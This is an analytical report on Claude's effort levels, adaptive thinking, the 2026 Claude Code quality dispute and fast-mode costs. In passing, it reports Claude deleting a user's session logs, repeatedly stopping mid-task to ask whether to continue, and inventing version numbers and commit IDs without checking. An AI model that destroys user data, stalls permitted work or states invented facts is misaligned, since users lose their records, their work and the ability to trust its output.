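| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51.9% | 45.7% |
| TerminalBench Hard (work in a terminal) | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.1% | 44.6% |
| Reasoning over long texts | 70.7% | 58.3% |
| Tau2 (customer service with tools) | 92.1% | 84.8% |

The largest gain in the table is in reasoning over long texts, which matters for agents that accumulate a long history. The score on CritPT, a set of hard, unpublished physics research problems, also rose from about 3% without thinking to 13% with it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026).

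Coding improved much less, with the Coding Index rising only half a point. The scientific programming score went up, but the score on TerminalBench Hard, the test most like Claude Code's everyday work, fell by 2.3 points. That drop may be chance, but it gives no sign that max effort helps with terminal work. Dataconomy lists 80.8% for both configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. That is the single score Anthropic published for the model, so it doesn't show whether thinking makes a difference there.

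The two configurations differ in both thinking and effort, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. Neither configuration uses adaptive thinking at high effort, which was Anthropic's suggested starting point.

At max effort with adaptive thinking, Opus 4.6 produced 58 million output tokens across the full set of tests, about twice as many as Opus 4.5 with thinking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced 130 million at its xhigh setting. The Opus 4.6 run cost $2,486 without discounts for cached input, including $1,450 for output at $25 per million tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 2.3 points higher than Opus 4.5 in scientific programming, but 3 points lower in long-text reasoning and 5 points lower in following instructions. The new model and the max setting both contributed to these changes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

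Delay should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the output. One of Hallie's diagrams shows a high-effort response with about seven times as many tokens as a low-effort response to the same prompt. At the same speed, the high-effort response would take about seven times as long to write. The diagram is an illustration, not an average for any model.

Anthropic describes diminishing returns at the highest effort levels for later models. On Opus 4.7, max effort adds a lot of cost for a small gain on most work and can cause overthinking on some simple tasks. Fable 5.2 reaches most of its capability at high effort, and raising effort from xhigh to max often adds little.

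A newer model can improve results more than a higher effort level. AI Productivity's *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that Opus 4.8 at low effort beat earlier Claude models at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Anthropic says that Fable 5 at lower effort levels often performs better than earlier models at xhigh. A user who moved from Opus 4.6 to either model could have lowered the effort level and still gotten better code.

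The amount of thinking at each level also varies between models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at xhigh and max. Anthropic advises developers to retest the levels with each new model.

### From optional thinking to thinking that stays on

In April 2026, Opus 4.7 added a fifth effort level, xhigh, between high and max. Anthropic intends it for coding and agent tasks that run for more than 30 minutes and use millions of tokens. All Things How reports that Claude Code made xhigh the default on the day of release. Opus 4.7 also follows the effort level more strictly than Opus 4.6. At low and medium effort, it does what the user asked and little more, so Anthropic advises raising the level if its reasoning seems shallow.

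Over the same period, Anthropic took away some of the older controls:

| Model | If the request has no thinking setting | Thinking budget | Turning thinking off |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Opus 4.5 | No thinking | Accepted | Accepted |
| Opus 4.6 | No thinking | Accepted but deprecated | Accepted |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | No thinking | Rejected | Accepted |
| Opus 5 | Adaptive thinking | Rejected | Accepted up to high effort |
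| Sonnet 5.5 | Adaptive thinking | Rejected | Rejected, but `between_tools` is available up to high effort |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Adaptive thinking | Rejected | Rejected |

A program that sends a thinking budget to Opus 4.7 or a later model gets an error. To fix this, the developer deletes the budget, requests adaptive thinking and chooses an effort level. But no effort level is equivalent to a fixed budget such as 10,000 tokens. Developers who relied on a budget for predictable costs can now only guide thinking through the effort level or set a hard limit that may cut off the answer.

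With thinking turned off, Opus 5 sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, which a harness can't carry out, or left internal formatting tags in its answer. This may be one reason Anthropic removed the option to turn it off from Opus 5.5. On Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, adaptive thinking is always on, but Claude can still skip thinking on an easy request. Developers who used to switch it off are supposed to lower the effort instead. Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, one level below the default for earlier Opus models.

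Sonnet 5.5 has a setting in between, `between_tools`. With it, Claude starts its answer or makes its first tool call without thinking first. Between later tool calls, it can still write progress updates, short notes telling the person watching what it has found and will do next. The setting doesn't work at xhigh or max effort, and a developer who uses it can't change the effort level during the conversation.

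## Did adaptive thinking and lower effort make Claude Code worse?

Anthropic said that lowering the default effort level made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026. It is less clear whether adaptive thinking did too. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, found turns in which Claude did no reasoning and invented facts. But Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the three causes it published on 23 April. None of the three had begun in February, when the first large decline appears in the best-known set of user logs.

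### What changed between February and April

By the middle of April, users on X, GitHub and Reddit were trading anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had happened to Claude, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported. They had several changes to choose from:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| :- | :- |
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 |
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default in Claude Code |
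| 3 or 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default effort level from high to medium |
| 5 to 12 March | Claude's reasoning disappears from one heavy user's session logs |
| 26 March | A bug starts to discard Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions |
| 7 April | Anthropic restores high effort as the default |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the bug |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 and adds an instruction to be brief |
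| 20 April | Anthropic removes that instruction |

Cherny dates the cut in effort to 3 March, while Anthropic dates it to 4 March. The order of events matters more than the exact day, because a change can't have caused a decline that started before it.

### Laurenzo's complaint

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She said the tool had been unusable for complex engineering since the February updates. She posted as StellarAccident, an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects to her through a LinkedIn post.

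*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's reconstruction of the dispute, attributes the data analysis to Ben Vanik. He posted the same figures under his own account and explained the method in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The data cover 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Vanik used Claude Code for systems programming, such as GPU drivers, and often let agents run for more than half an hour on their own.

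| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the first period, Claude would read the file it was about to change, look at related files and tests, and search for other uses of the code. Later it often read only the file itself, or nothing. One result was that it inserted new code between a function and the comment that described it.

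Most of the fall in reading came before 8 March, while most of the rise in interruptions came afterwards. This could mean that more than one thing went wrong, or that Vanik was watching more closely by then because users had begun to report problems.

### Measuring reasoning that nobody can read

Vanik also estimated how much Claude was thinking. Every thinking block in his logs contained readable text until 4 March, but by 12 March none did. Each block still had an encrypted copy of its reasoning, called a signature, and longer reasoning produces a longer signature.

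In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Vanik could therefore estimate the length of missing text from the length of the signature. The median block fell 67%, from about 2,200 characters between 30 January and 8 February to about 720 in late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after 12 March.

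If these estimates are right, most of the fall came before Anthropic lowered the default effort level and before Claude Code hid the reasoning, so neither change can explain that part of the fall.

However, the median thinking block could get shorter without Claude thinking less in total. Adaptive thinking lets Claude reason between tool calls, which may split one long block into several short ones. Three blocks of 700 characters contain nearly as much text as one block of 2,200, but their median length is less than a third as long. Vanik doesn't give the total amount of thinking per task, which would show whether Claude thought less.

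### What else had changed in Vanik's work

Judging by the percentages in the table, the first period, which serves as the baseline, had only about 1,200 edits, while each later period had more than 14,000. Claude had deleted Vanik's logs for most of January.

The baseline also mixes two models, because it starts six days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Vanik doesn't separate the figures by model. His weekly figures show 21.8 reads per edit in the last days of January and 6.3 in the week of 2 February. That drop came before adaptive thinking was the default. The ratio then fell to 5.2 in the week of 9 February and 2.8 the week after, which is more consistent with adaptive thinking being a cause.

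Vanik also changed how he used Claude Code. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In early March he moved to five to ten or more at once, across ten projects. A new project has less existing code to read, and a person supervising ten sessions gives each one less attention. Either could lower the number of reads per edit without any change to Claude.

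His most widely repeated comparison is probably wrong. He counted 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold increase, and estimated that the cost rose from $345 to $42,121. But he also counted 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt needs at least one request, so the February records must be incomplete. He also assumed prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, three times what Opus 4.6 cost. At the right price, the March total would be about $14,000.

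Claude wrote the analysis, and some of its smaller numbers are inconsistent too. Vanik had built a script that stopped Claude from ending its turn when it used phrases such as "should I continue". The script did this 173 times after 8 March, according to the summary, but the counts by category add up to 149 and the counts by day to 176. The summary also stresses that the script never did so before 8 March. But Vanik wrote the script in response to this behavior, so the zero count before then is weak evidence that the behavior was new.

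The logs are still good evidence that Vanik's sessions got worse, because reads and edits are simple to count and the change was large and lasted for weeks. They are only weak evidence of what caused the decline.

### Cherny's first reply

Cherny answered on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the interface and did not affect how much Claude thought or its thinking budget. The change was meant to reduce delays, and users could restore the reasoning summaries with the setting `showThinkingSummaries: true`. He added that when Claude analyzed the logs, it may have wrongly inferred a lack of thinking from the missing text.

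That is a reasonable answer to the charge that hiding the reasoning reduced it. But it doesn't explain the 67% fall, which Vanik measured in February, when the reasoning was still visible. Cherny accepted that adaptive thinking and the lower effort level would also have affected thinking depth. He described both as February changes, but the date he gave for the lower effort level was in March, so of the two, only adaptive thinking could have affected the February figures.

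In his post, Cherny denied that hiding Claude's reasoning had reduced it, but he named two changes that might have. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, summarizes this more broadly as a claim that Claude's reasoning had not been reduced.

He defended the lower effort level as a good compromise between intelligence, latency and cost for most users. Claude Code had shown a dialog box about it and displayed the effort level the first few times a user opened the program. At least one user on Hacker News hadn't noticed, and lost about a day's work before finding the setting.

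Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Nolan notes recent outages and stricter usage limits at peak hours, but also an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that the company does not degrade its models to meet demand. Vanik's logs provide little evidence for the suspicion. If Anthropic had been rationing thinking at busy times, Claude should have thought more in the evening and at night than during American working hours. It thought about 10% more in the evening and at night before 8 March, but about 18% less afterwards. Less thinking does save Anthropic money, whatever the reason for the change.

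### Five transcripts with invented facts

Hacker News user JamesSwift sent Anthropic five session transcripts. After reading them, bcherny reported that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not to blame. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it made up a version number for Stripe's payment API, the end of a git commit ID, and a list of Linux packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

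Cherny said the data pointed to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns" and that Anthropic was investigating. In the meantime, users could set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING` to 1, which gives Claude a fixed thinking budget.

This is the best public evidence against adaptive thinking, because Cherny could see both the settings and whether Claude had reasoned. All three errors involved specific details that Claude could have looked up. A model that doesn't reason first will probably treat a request for a version number as easy.

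Still, five transcripts from one dissatisfied user are a small sample, and Cherny didn't say how many turns in them had no reasoning. Claude is supposed to skip thinking on routine steps, so the sessions probably contained many such turns with no mistake. Three mistakes in five turns without reasoning would mean adaptive thinking had a serious fault, while three in five hundred would be a rare misjudgment.

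Users who turned adaptive thinking off disagreed about whether it helped. One said it made a huge difference. *Thinking Depth Regression* mentions another who saw no invented facts in the next 20 hours, while using 30% to 40% more tokens. JamesSwift, whose transcripts had led to the advice, also turned it off and soon posted new sessions that were just as bad. In one, Claude answered a question without any research and reached the wrong conclusion. He decided that the setting did not fix the problem.

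His experience shows that adaptive thinking was not his only problem. It may still have caused the original errors, since a fixed thinking budget doesn't guarantee a right answer either. A bug that discarded Claude's reasoning may also have affected some sessions at the time, and turning off adaptive thinking would not have fixed it.

Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's complaint before Cherny's second reply, which came about five hours after the first. Several users asked why it stayed closed if Anthropic was now investigating a fault. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

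### The three causes Anthropic confirmed

On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The changes did not affect the API.

At high effort, some Opus 4.6 users waited so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic therefore made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. After complaints, it made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic restored high as the default and called the change to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

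Anthropic's test results and the users' complaints are compatible. A slight average loss across many tasks can include a large loss on the hardest ones, and users with hard tasks had the most reason to complain. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the loss, so outsiders can't check how slight it was.

**Lost reasoning.** Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, a session's prompt cache expires, which makes the next request expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Cherny, in which a session holds 900,000 tokens and a single message after a break uses up a large part of the user's allowance. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce the cost of resuming a session by removing old reasoning once, when the user came back.

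After a user took a break, a bug made Claude Code delete Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn. Suppose a session has thirty blocks of reasoning when the user goes to lunch. Claude Code was meant to delete all but the latest block once, then let new ones build up. Instead, it told the API with each new request to keep only the latest block, so Claude never had more than one. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn.

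Claude could still see what it had done, but not why. For example, it might see an odd-looking check it had left in the login code and remove it, thinking it was a mistake, because it could no longer see that an old version of the app depended on it. Anthropic says users noticed this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The bug also changed the beginning of each request, so the prompt cache no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances so quickly. It was probably not the only reason. *Thinking Depth Regression* describes a separate analysis of 119,866 requests, which found that Claude Code had switched most of its caching from one hour to five minutes in early March, almost three weeks before the bug.

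Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed thinking hid it in most sessions. Anthropic calls sessions left idle for over an hour a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open and guessed that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no harm. Anthropic then ran broader tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see each one's effect. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it.

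A 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and few users could have noticed it on their own. One Reddit user claimed that the instruction was still there after Anthropic said it was gone, and wrote a script to counteract it. That user's impression of better output is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ treats the script's success as confirmation.

### What the postmortem leaves open

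The postmortem confirms users' complaints that Claude Code got worse. Willison concludes that the harness caused the problems rather than the models, which is right for the three faults that Anthropic lists.

The three causes don't fit all of Laurenzo's complaint, though, because it covers February, before any of them began. The first began on 4 March, when Vanik's estimates of thinking had already fallen by two thirds. The bug began on 26 March, after the last period in his main comparison, and the instruction to be brief came two weeks after Laurenzo filed her complaint. InfoQ finds that her symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, but adds that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim.

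Those dates are consistent with adaptive thinking as the cause, but also with the new model or Vanik's new way of working. The postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause or give the result of the investigation Cherny had mentioned. A reader noticed the omission in the Hacker News discussion. Another recalled reports of worse results in other companies' harnesses, which changes to Claude Code could not explain.

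*Thinking Depth Regression*, whose author at first blamed adaptive thinking, suggests three reasons for the omission. The bug may have produced the same symptoms, since a session that loses its reasoning looks much like one that never had any. The lower effort level may have caused the missing reasoning. Or Cherny's first explanation may have been wrong.

The second reason doesn't apply to JamesSwift's sessions, which ran at high effort. The first is possible because the bug was active at the time, but the bug discarded old reasoning, while Cherny described turns that produced no reasoning at all. A fourth possibility is that Anthropic was looking for changes that had gone wrong and regarded an occasional misjudgment by adaptive thinking as a limit of the model.

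On 13 April, bcherny (2026) listed adaptive thinking among the explanations Anthropic had ruled out, but according to *Thinking Depth Regression*, he was answering complaints about allowances running out too fast. Adaptive thinking could still cause mistakes even if it didn't cause that problem.

Chance may also explain some of the complaints. A user in the same Hacker News discussion asked Claude four times for a plan for the same small app, without changing the settings. The first and fourth plans were good and the other two were useless. Someone who got a good plan in January and a useless one in March could easily conclude that the model had gotten worse.

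Anthropic has confirmed the lower effort level, the bug and the harmful instruction. Adaptive thinking plausibly gave some requests too little thought, since a senior Anthropic employee saw signs of this in real sessions. But neither Vanik's analysis nor the postmortem compares adaptive thinking with a fixed budget on the same work, so they can't show whether adaptive thinking made Claude Code worse overall.

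### A test of adaptive thinking

A fair test would give Opus 4.6 the same coding tasks with adaptive thinking on and off. Every run would use the same starting code, Claude Code version, instructions and effort level. Researchers would turn adaptive thinking on or off at random for each run. They would count how many solutions passed hidden tests, how many facts Claude invented, and how often it edited files it had not read.

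Testing at both medium and high effort, for four combinations in all, would also show whether adaptive thinking does more harm at medium effort. That matters because adaptive thinking and medium effort were both defaults in Claude Code from early March to 7 April, and ordinary users could not tell their effects apart.

A fixed thinking budget may do better than adaptive thinking only because Claude thinks more, as the reported 30% to 40% increase in tokens suggests. To rule this out, the researchers would need to adjust the budget until both settings used about the same number of thinking tokens on average. If the fixed budget still did better, adaptive thinking would be distributing its tokens badly.

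Turning adaptive thinking off also stops Opus 4.6 from thinking between tool calls, so the two settings differ in when Claude can think as well as in who decides how much. *Thinking Depth Regression* kept adaptive thinking on by default for this reason and used a fixed budget only for selected sessions. A second set of tasks that need no tools would remove the difference in timing, because Claude would do all its thinking at the start under either setting.

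The researchers should also record how much Claude thought in each turn, including turns that went well. They could then work out how often a turn without reasoning leads to a mistake, the figure missing from Cherny's account.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose Claude completes 80% of tasks with one setting and 77% with the other. The test would need about 2,900 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. For a fall from 80% to 60%, about 80 runs per setting would be enough. If adaptive thinking caused a decline as dramatic as the one Laurenzo described, the test should therefore need fairly few runs to confirm it. Users and a company's routine tests could both miss a small decline.

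The same test can't be run on Opus 4.7, which rejects fixed budgets. Anthropic released that model while users were still arguing about the workaround, and anyone who had gone back to a fixed budget on Opus 4.6 had to give it up to use the newer model.

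## What does fast mode speed up, and when is it worth its price?

Fast mode makes the same model write its output, including its thinking, up to 2.5 times as fast. It does not shorten the wait for the first token or the time that tests and other tools take. At launch it cost six times the standard price, which was hard to justify unless somebody was waiting for the result. By November 2026 it cost twice the standard price, cheap enough for much everyday interactive work.

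### How much of a turn gets faster

API developers turn on fast mode by adding `speed: "fast"` to a request. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes it as a faster configuration of the same model, with no change in intelligence or capabilities. It generates more output tokens per second, but the model still takes about as long to process the conversation before the first token appears.

Suppose a turn takes ten minutes. Claude writes and thinks for five of them, and the other five go to running tests, reading files and waiting for first tokens. Fast mode cuts the writing and thinking to two minutes, so the whole turn takes seven and is only about 1.4 times as fast. Amdahl's law limits this speedup, as it limits the speedup from adding agents.

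| Share of a ten-minute turn spent generating | Length in fast mode |
| :- | :- |
| 20% | 8.8 minutes |
| 50% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 5.2 minutes |

Fast mode helps a lot when an agent thinks at length before a small edit, but very little when the agent spends most of its time waiting for a slow test suite. In that case, speeding up the tests might help more. These figures also assume the full 2.5 times speedup, which Anthropic gives as a maximum, not an average.

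### Why faster output costs more

Anthropic has not disclosed how fast mode works. The most common outside explanation is that it puts fewer users in each batch.

To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. This takes the same time for one user as for a thousand, so providers generate the next token for many users at once, in a batch. In *Reiner Pope*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, why six times the price buys 2.5 times the speed. Pope's main answer was batch size. Without batching, the cost per token could be a thousand times higher. But each user also adds calculations and a conversation history that the chips must read, so everyone in a large batch waits longer for the next token.

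Suppose a group of chips serves 2,000 users at 60 tokens per second each, or 120,000 tokens per second in total. To give each user 150 tokens per second, the provider has to make the batch smaller. If only 400 users fit, the total falls to 60,000 and each token costs twice as much to produce. If only 133 fit, the total is about 20,000 and each token costs six times as much. These multiples match fast mode's current and launch prices, respectively, but prices also depend on what customers will pay, so they don't show how large Anthropic's batches are.

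This account also implies a limit on how much speed a customer can buy on the same hardware, because the chips have to read the weights for every token even when they serve a single user. Enlarging an already very large batch hardly reduces the cost, so Pope's analysis suggests that a "slow mode" would save little. Anthropic does sell a Batch API at half price for requests that can wait, but fast mode doesn't work with it.

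The programmer Sean Goedecke made the same guess about small batches in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*. He first compared fast mode to a bus that leaves as soon as one passenger gets on, but corrected the comparison after a reader pointed out that waiting for a batch to fill delays only the first token. Another reader suggested speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead, checks the guesses in parallel and throws away the wrong ones. Guessing further ahead would give faster output but waste more computation. Goedecke thought this explanation was possible but was not convinced. Pope also mentions the technique as a second effect.

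On launch day, users in surprisetalk's *Speed up responses with fast mode*, a Hacker News discussion, suggested other explanations: priority in the queue, newer hardware, and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely. Priority alone is unlikely to explain the speed, because it would mainly shorten the wait for the first token, which fast mode doesn't promise to improve. Quantization would contradict Anthropic's May guide, *Fast mode (beta)*, which says fast mode uses the same weights.

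### Launch prices and billing

At launch, fast mode on Opus 4.6 cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 at standard speed. Anthropic halved the fast-mode prices through 16 February, to three times the standard rate. Willison calculated full prices of $60 and $225 for prompts above 200,000 tokens. By May, Anthropic had dropped this surcharge for long prompts. heise online's *Claude Code* misstates the launch price as $30 per 150 million tokens.

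Subscriptions don't include fast mode, so even subscribers who have used none of their monthly allowance pay for it with usage credits, which cover work beyond their plan. One user in surprisetalk's discussion who paid $200 a month called this "ridiculous", and another called the price "absolutely nuts". Anthropic was offering subscribers $50 of free credit at the time, which at full price would buy about 330,000 output tokens, or 37 minutes of writing at 150 tokens per second, with nothing left for input.

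Anthropic's release notes for 28 May seem to contradict this, since they say that Max plan users "now default to fast mode" on Opus 4.8. This probably meant that fast mode, once switched on, would now use Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Claude Code guide from June still said that subscribers could pay for fast mode only with usage credits.

Companies on Team and Enterprise plans have to enable fast mode before their employees can use it. Once a user turns it on, it normally stays on in later sessions, so they may keep paying for it after the urgent work is done. Administrators can make every session start at standard speed.

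Fast mode also has its own rate limits, which cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute. When a user reaches the limit, Claude Code continues at standard speed and price, turns the lightning-bolt icon gray, and returns to fast mode after a cooldown. It also switches to standard speed if the credits run out. A program that calls the API gets an error when it reaches the rate limit, and has to wait or resend the request at standard speed. Each successful response includes the speed the API used.

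### Switching in the middle of a conversation

Turning on fast mode late in a session is expensive because fast and standard requests don't share a prompt cache. The first fast request is therefore billed at the full input price for the whole conversation. The table shows the input cost of one request with a history of 100,000 tokens, using prices from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* and *Pricing*. The figures leave out the extra charge for storing the history in the new cache.

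| Request | Opus 4.6 at launch prices | Opus 5.5 in November |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Standard speed, cached | $0.05 | $0.02 |
| First fast request, uncached | $3.00 | $0.80 |
| Later fast requests, cached | $0.30 | $0.04 |

With a history of 900,000 tokens, the first fast request on Opus 4.6 would cost $27 before Claude wrote anything.

In June, Anthropic told users they would pay this charge only once per conversation, however often they switched speeds. By November, it warned that each later switch would reprocess part or all of the conversation without the cache. An automatic fallback also changes the speed, so a user who keeps hitting the rate limit may pay the charge repeatedly.

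Turning fast mode on for one urgent question and then off therefore saves less money than it seems to. As with effort levels, the cheapest time to switch is at the start of a session or just after compaction, when the history is short.

### The price of an hour saved

At an assumed 60 tokens per second, Opus 4.6 takes 4.6 hours to write a million tokens, and fast mode cuts this to 1.9 hours. At the launch price, the user pays an extra $125 to save 2.8 hours, or about $45 per hour saved. In the ten-minute turn above, Claude writes 18,000 tokens, so fast mode saves three minutes for an extra $2.25.

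The assumed speed is realistic. Goedecke gives 65 tokens per second for Opus 4.6, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Opus 5. If the standard speed is higher than assumed, fast mode saves less time, so each saved hour costs more. At 65 tokens per second, each saved hour costs $49.

In a long session, the history re-sent with each request can cost more than the output. Suppose Claude writes 1,000 tokens per request and the history averages 100,000 cached tokens. A million output tokens then take 1,000 requests, which read 100 million tokens from the cache. On Opus 4.6, those cache reads cost $50 at standard speed and $300 in fast mode. Including them raises the extra cost of fast mode from $125 for the output alone to $375, or $135 for each hour saved.

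| Model and prices | Cost per hour saved, output only | With 100,000 tokens of cached history |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Opus 4.6, launch | $45 | $135 |
| Opus 5.5, November | $7 | $14 |
| Fable 5.2, November | $14 | $22 |

All three rows assume 60 tokens per second and leave out new input, such as the results of tool calls.

A company that pays $100 an hour for a developer's time would have saved money at $45 but lost money at $135. The saving at $45 assumes that the developer would otherwise have sat idle while waiting. Someone who answers email or supervises another session while Claude works gains less from a shorter wait. But a user in surprisetalk's discussion pointed out that faster responses might spare people from switching between several agents, which is tiring and hard to price.

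### Fast mode or lower effort

Lowering the effort level also shortens the wait and reduces the cost, but Claude reasons less. Fast mode shortens the wait without reducing Claude's reasoning, at a higher price.

Suppose Claude would use 6,000 output tokens, mostly thinking, to explain a bug, and that a lower effort level would cut this to 2,400. At 60 tokens per second, the two methods save the same amount of time:

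| Setting | Time to write | Output cost, Opus 4.6 at launch | Output cost, Opus 5.5 in November |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Standard speed | 100 seconds | $0.15 | $0.12 |
| Fast mode | 40 seconds | $0.90 | $0.24 |
| Lower effort, standard speed | 40 seconds | $0.06 | $0.05 |

At launch, fast mode cost fifteen times as much as lower effort for the same waiting time. It now costs about five times as much. Lower effort may also save time by reducing the number of tool calls, which fast mode can't do.

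But the cheaper answer may be wrong. Goedecke argues that people who use coding agents spend most of their time dealing with mistakes rather than waiting, so more speed isn't worth 20% more mistakes. He was writing about a smaller, faster OpenAI model, but the argument also applies to lower effort on a hard problem. If Claude overlooks the cause of a bug, the user loses far more than the minute saved.

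Lower effort is the better choice for routine edits. Fast mode suits a difficult bug that is keeping customers out of their accounts, because the engineers need a careful answer soon. For simple tasks where speed matters most, Anthropic suggests combining fast mode with lower effort.

### When a long task is worth speeding up

Anthropic recommends fast mode for quick rounds of code changes, live debugging and tight deadlines. It advises standard speed for long autonomous tasks, batch processing, automated tests and builds, and work where cost matters most. Anthropic's API guide from May, however, presents fast mode as suitable for "latency-sensitive and agentic workflows". The two pieces of advice are compatible if someone is waiting for the agent, but the length of a task doesn't determine whether anyone is.

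Fast mode would cut a ten-hour task to seven hours if Claude spends half of the original time generating. The saved time helps if the developer starts the task at 9 a.m., because it finishes at 4 p.m. instead of 7 p.m., early enough to review the work and correct mistakes the same day. It doesn't help if the task starts at 6 p.m. and finishes at 1 a.m. instead of 4 a.m. Claude would write about 1.1 million tokens in either case. Fast mode would have added about $135 to the output cost on Opus 4.6 at launch, and adds about $22 on Opus 5.5.

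Fast mode can also save time when one agent is waiting for another. Suppose one agent needs an hour to build an API, a second needs 40 minutes to build a web page, and a third can't test them together until both are ready. Speeding up the second agent doesn't help, because the third still has to wait for the API. If the first agent spends half its hour generating output, fast mode lets the third start 18 minutes earlier. That is worth paying for only if someone needs the final result sooner. Each teammate in an agent team keeps the speed it started with, so the user has to identify the task that will delay the others before the work begins.

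Anthropic's advice is therefore a good default for work that runs overnight or on a schedule, but it is too broad for long tasks during the working day, particularly at the lower prices.

### From six times the price to twice

Anthropic extended fast mode to Opus 4.7 on 12 May, at the same price as on Opus 4.6. The price fell sharply with Opus 4.8 on 28 May, to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice that model's standard price. The claimed speed was still 2.5 times the standard, so either fast output had become cheaper to produce or Anthropic was accepting a smaller margin. Fast mode has also cost twice the standard price on every model that has gained it since.

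| Model | Standard price, input/output | Fast price, input/output | Multiple |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Opus 4.6 at launch | $5/$25 | $30/$150 | 6 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5/$25 | $10/$50 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | $8/$40 | 2 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | $16/$80 | 2 |

Fast mode on Opus 5.5 costs the same per uncached token as Fable 5.2 at standard speed. At that price, a user can choose between a faster model and a more capable one. On FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2 and 62.3% for Opus 5.5.

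Anthropic removed fast mode from Opus 4.6 on 29 June and from Opus 4.7 on 24 July. Fast requests to Opus 4.6 still succeed, but they run at standard speed and price, so a developer who doesn't check the reported speed may notice only that the program has become slower. Fast requests to Opus 4.7 return an error. Anthropic scheduled fast mode on Opus 4.8 to end on 30 November, when fast requests to that model would also start returning errors. Fast mode lasted only about ten weeks on Opus 4.7, so companies that depend on it have to be ready to change models often.

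In June, API customers had to join a waiting list or ask their account manager for fast mode access, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist*. Paying API customers can now use fast mode on Opus 5.5 without applying. At launch, none of the three big cloud platforms offered it. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry now do, but Amazon Bedrock does not.

Standard speed has improved too. *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 writes more than 30% faster than Opus 5. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a gain of up to 30% for Fable 5.2 over Fable 5.1. On launch day, one Hacker News user feared that Anthropic would slow down the standard service to sell the fast one. These gains make that look unlikely, though they are gains between different models. Another user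 predicted that fast mode would soon cost nothing extra, which has not happened.

### Fast options in other products

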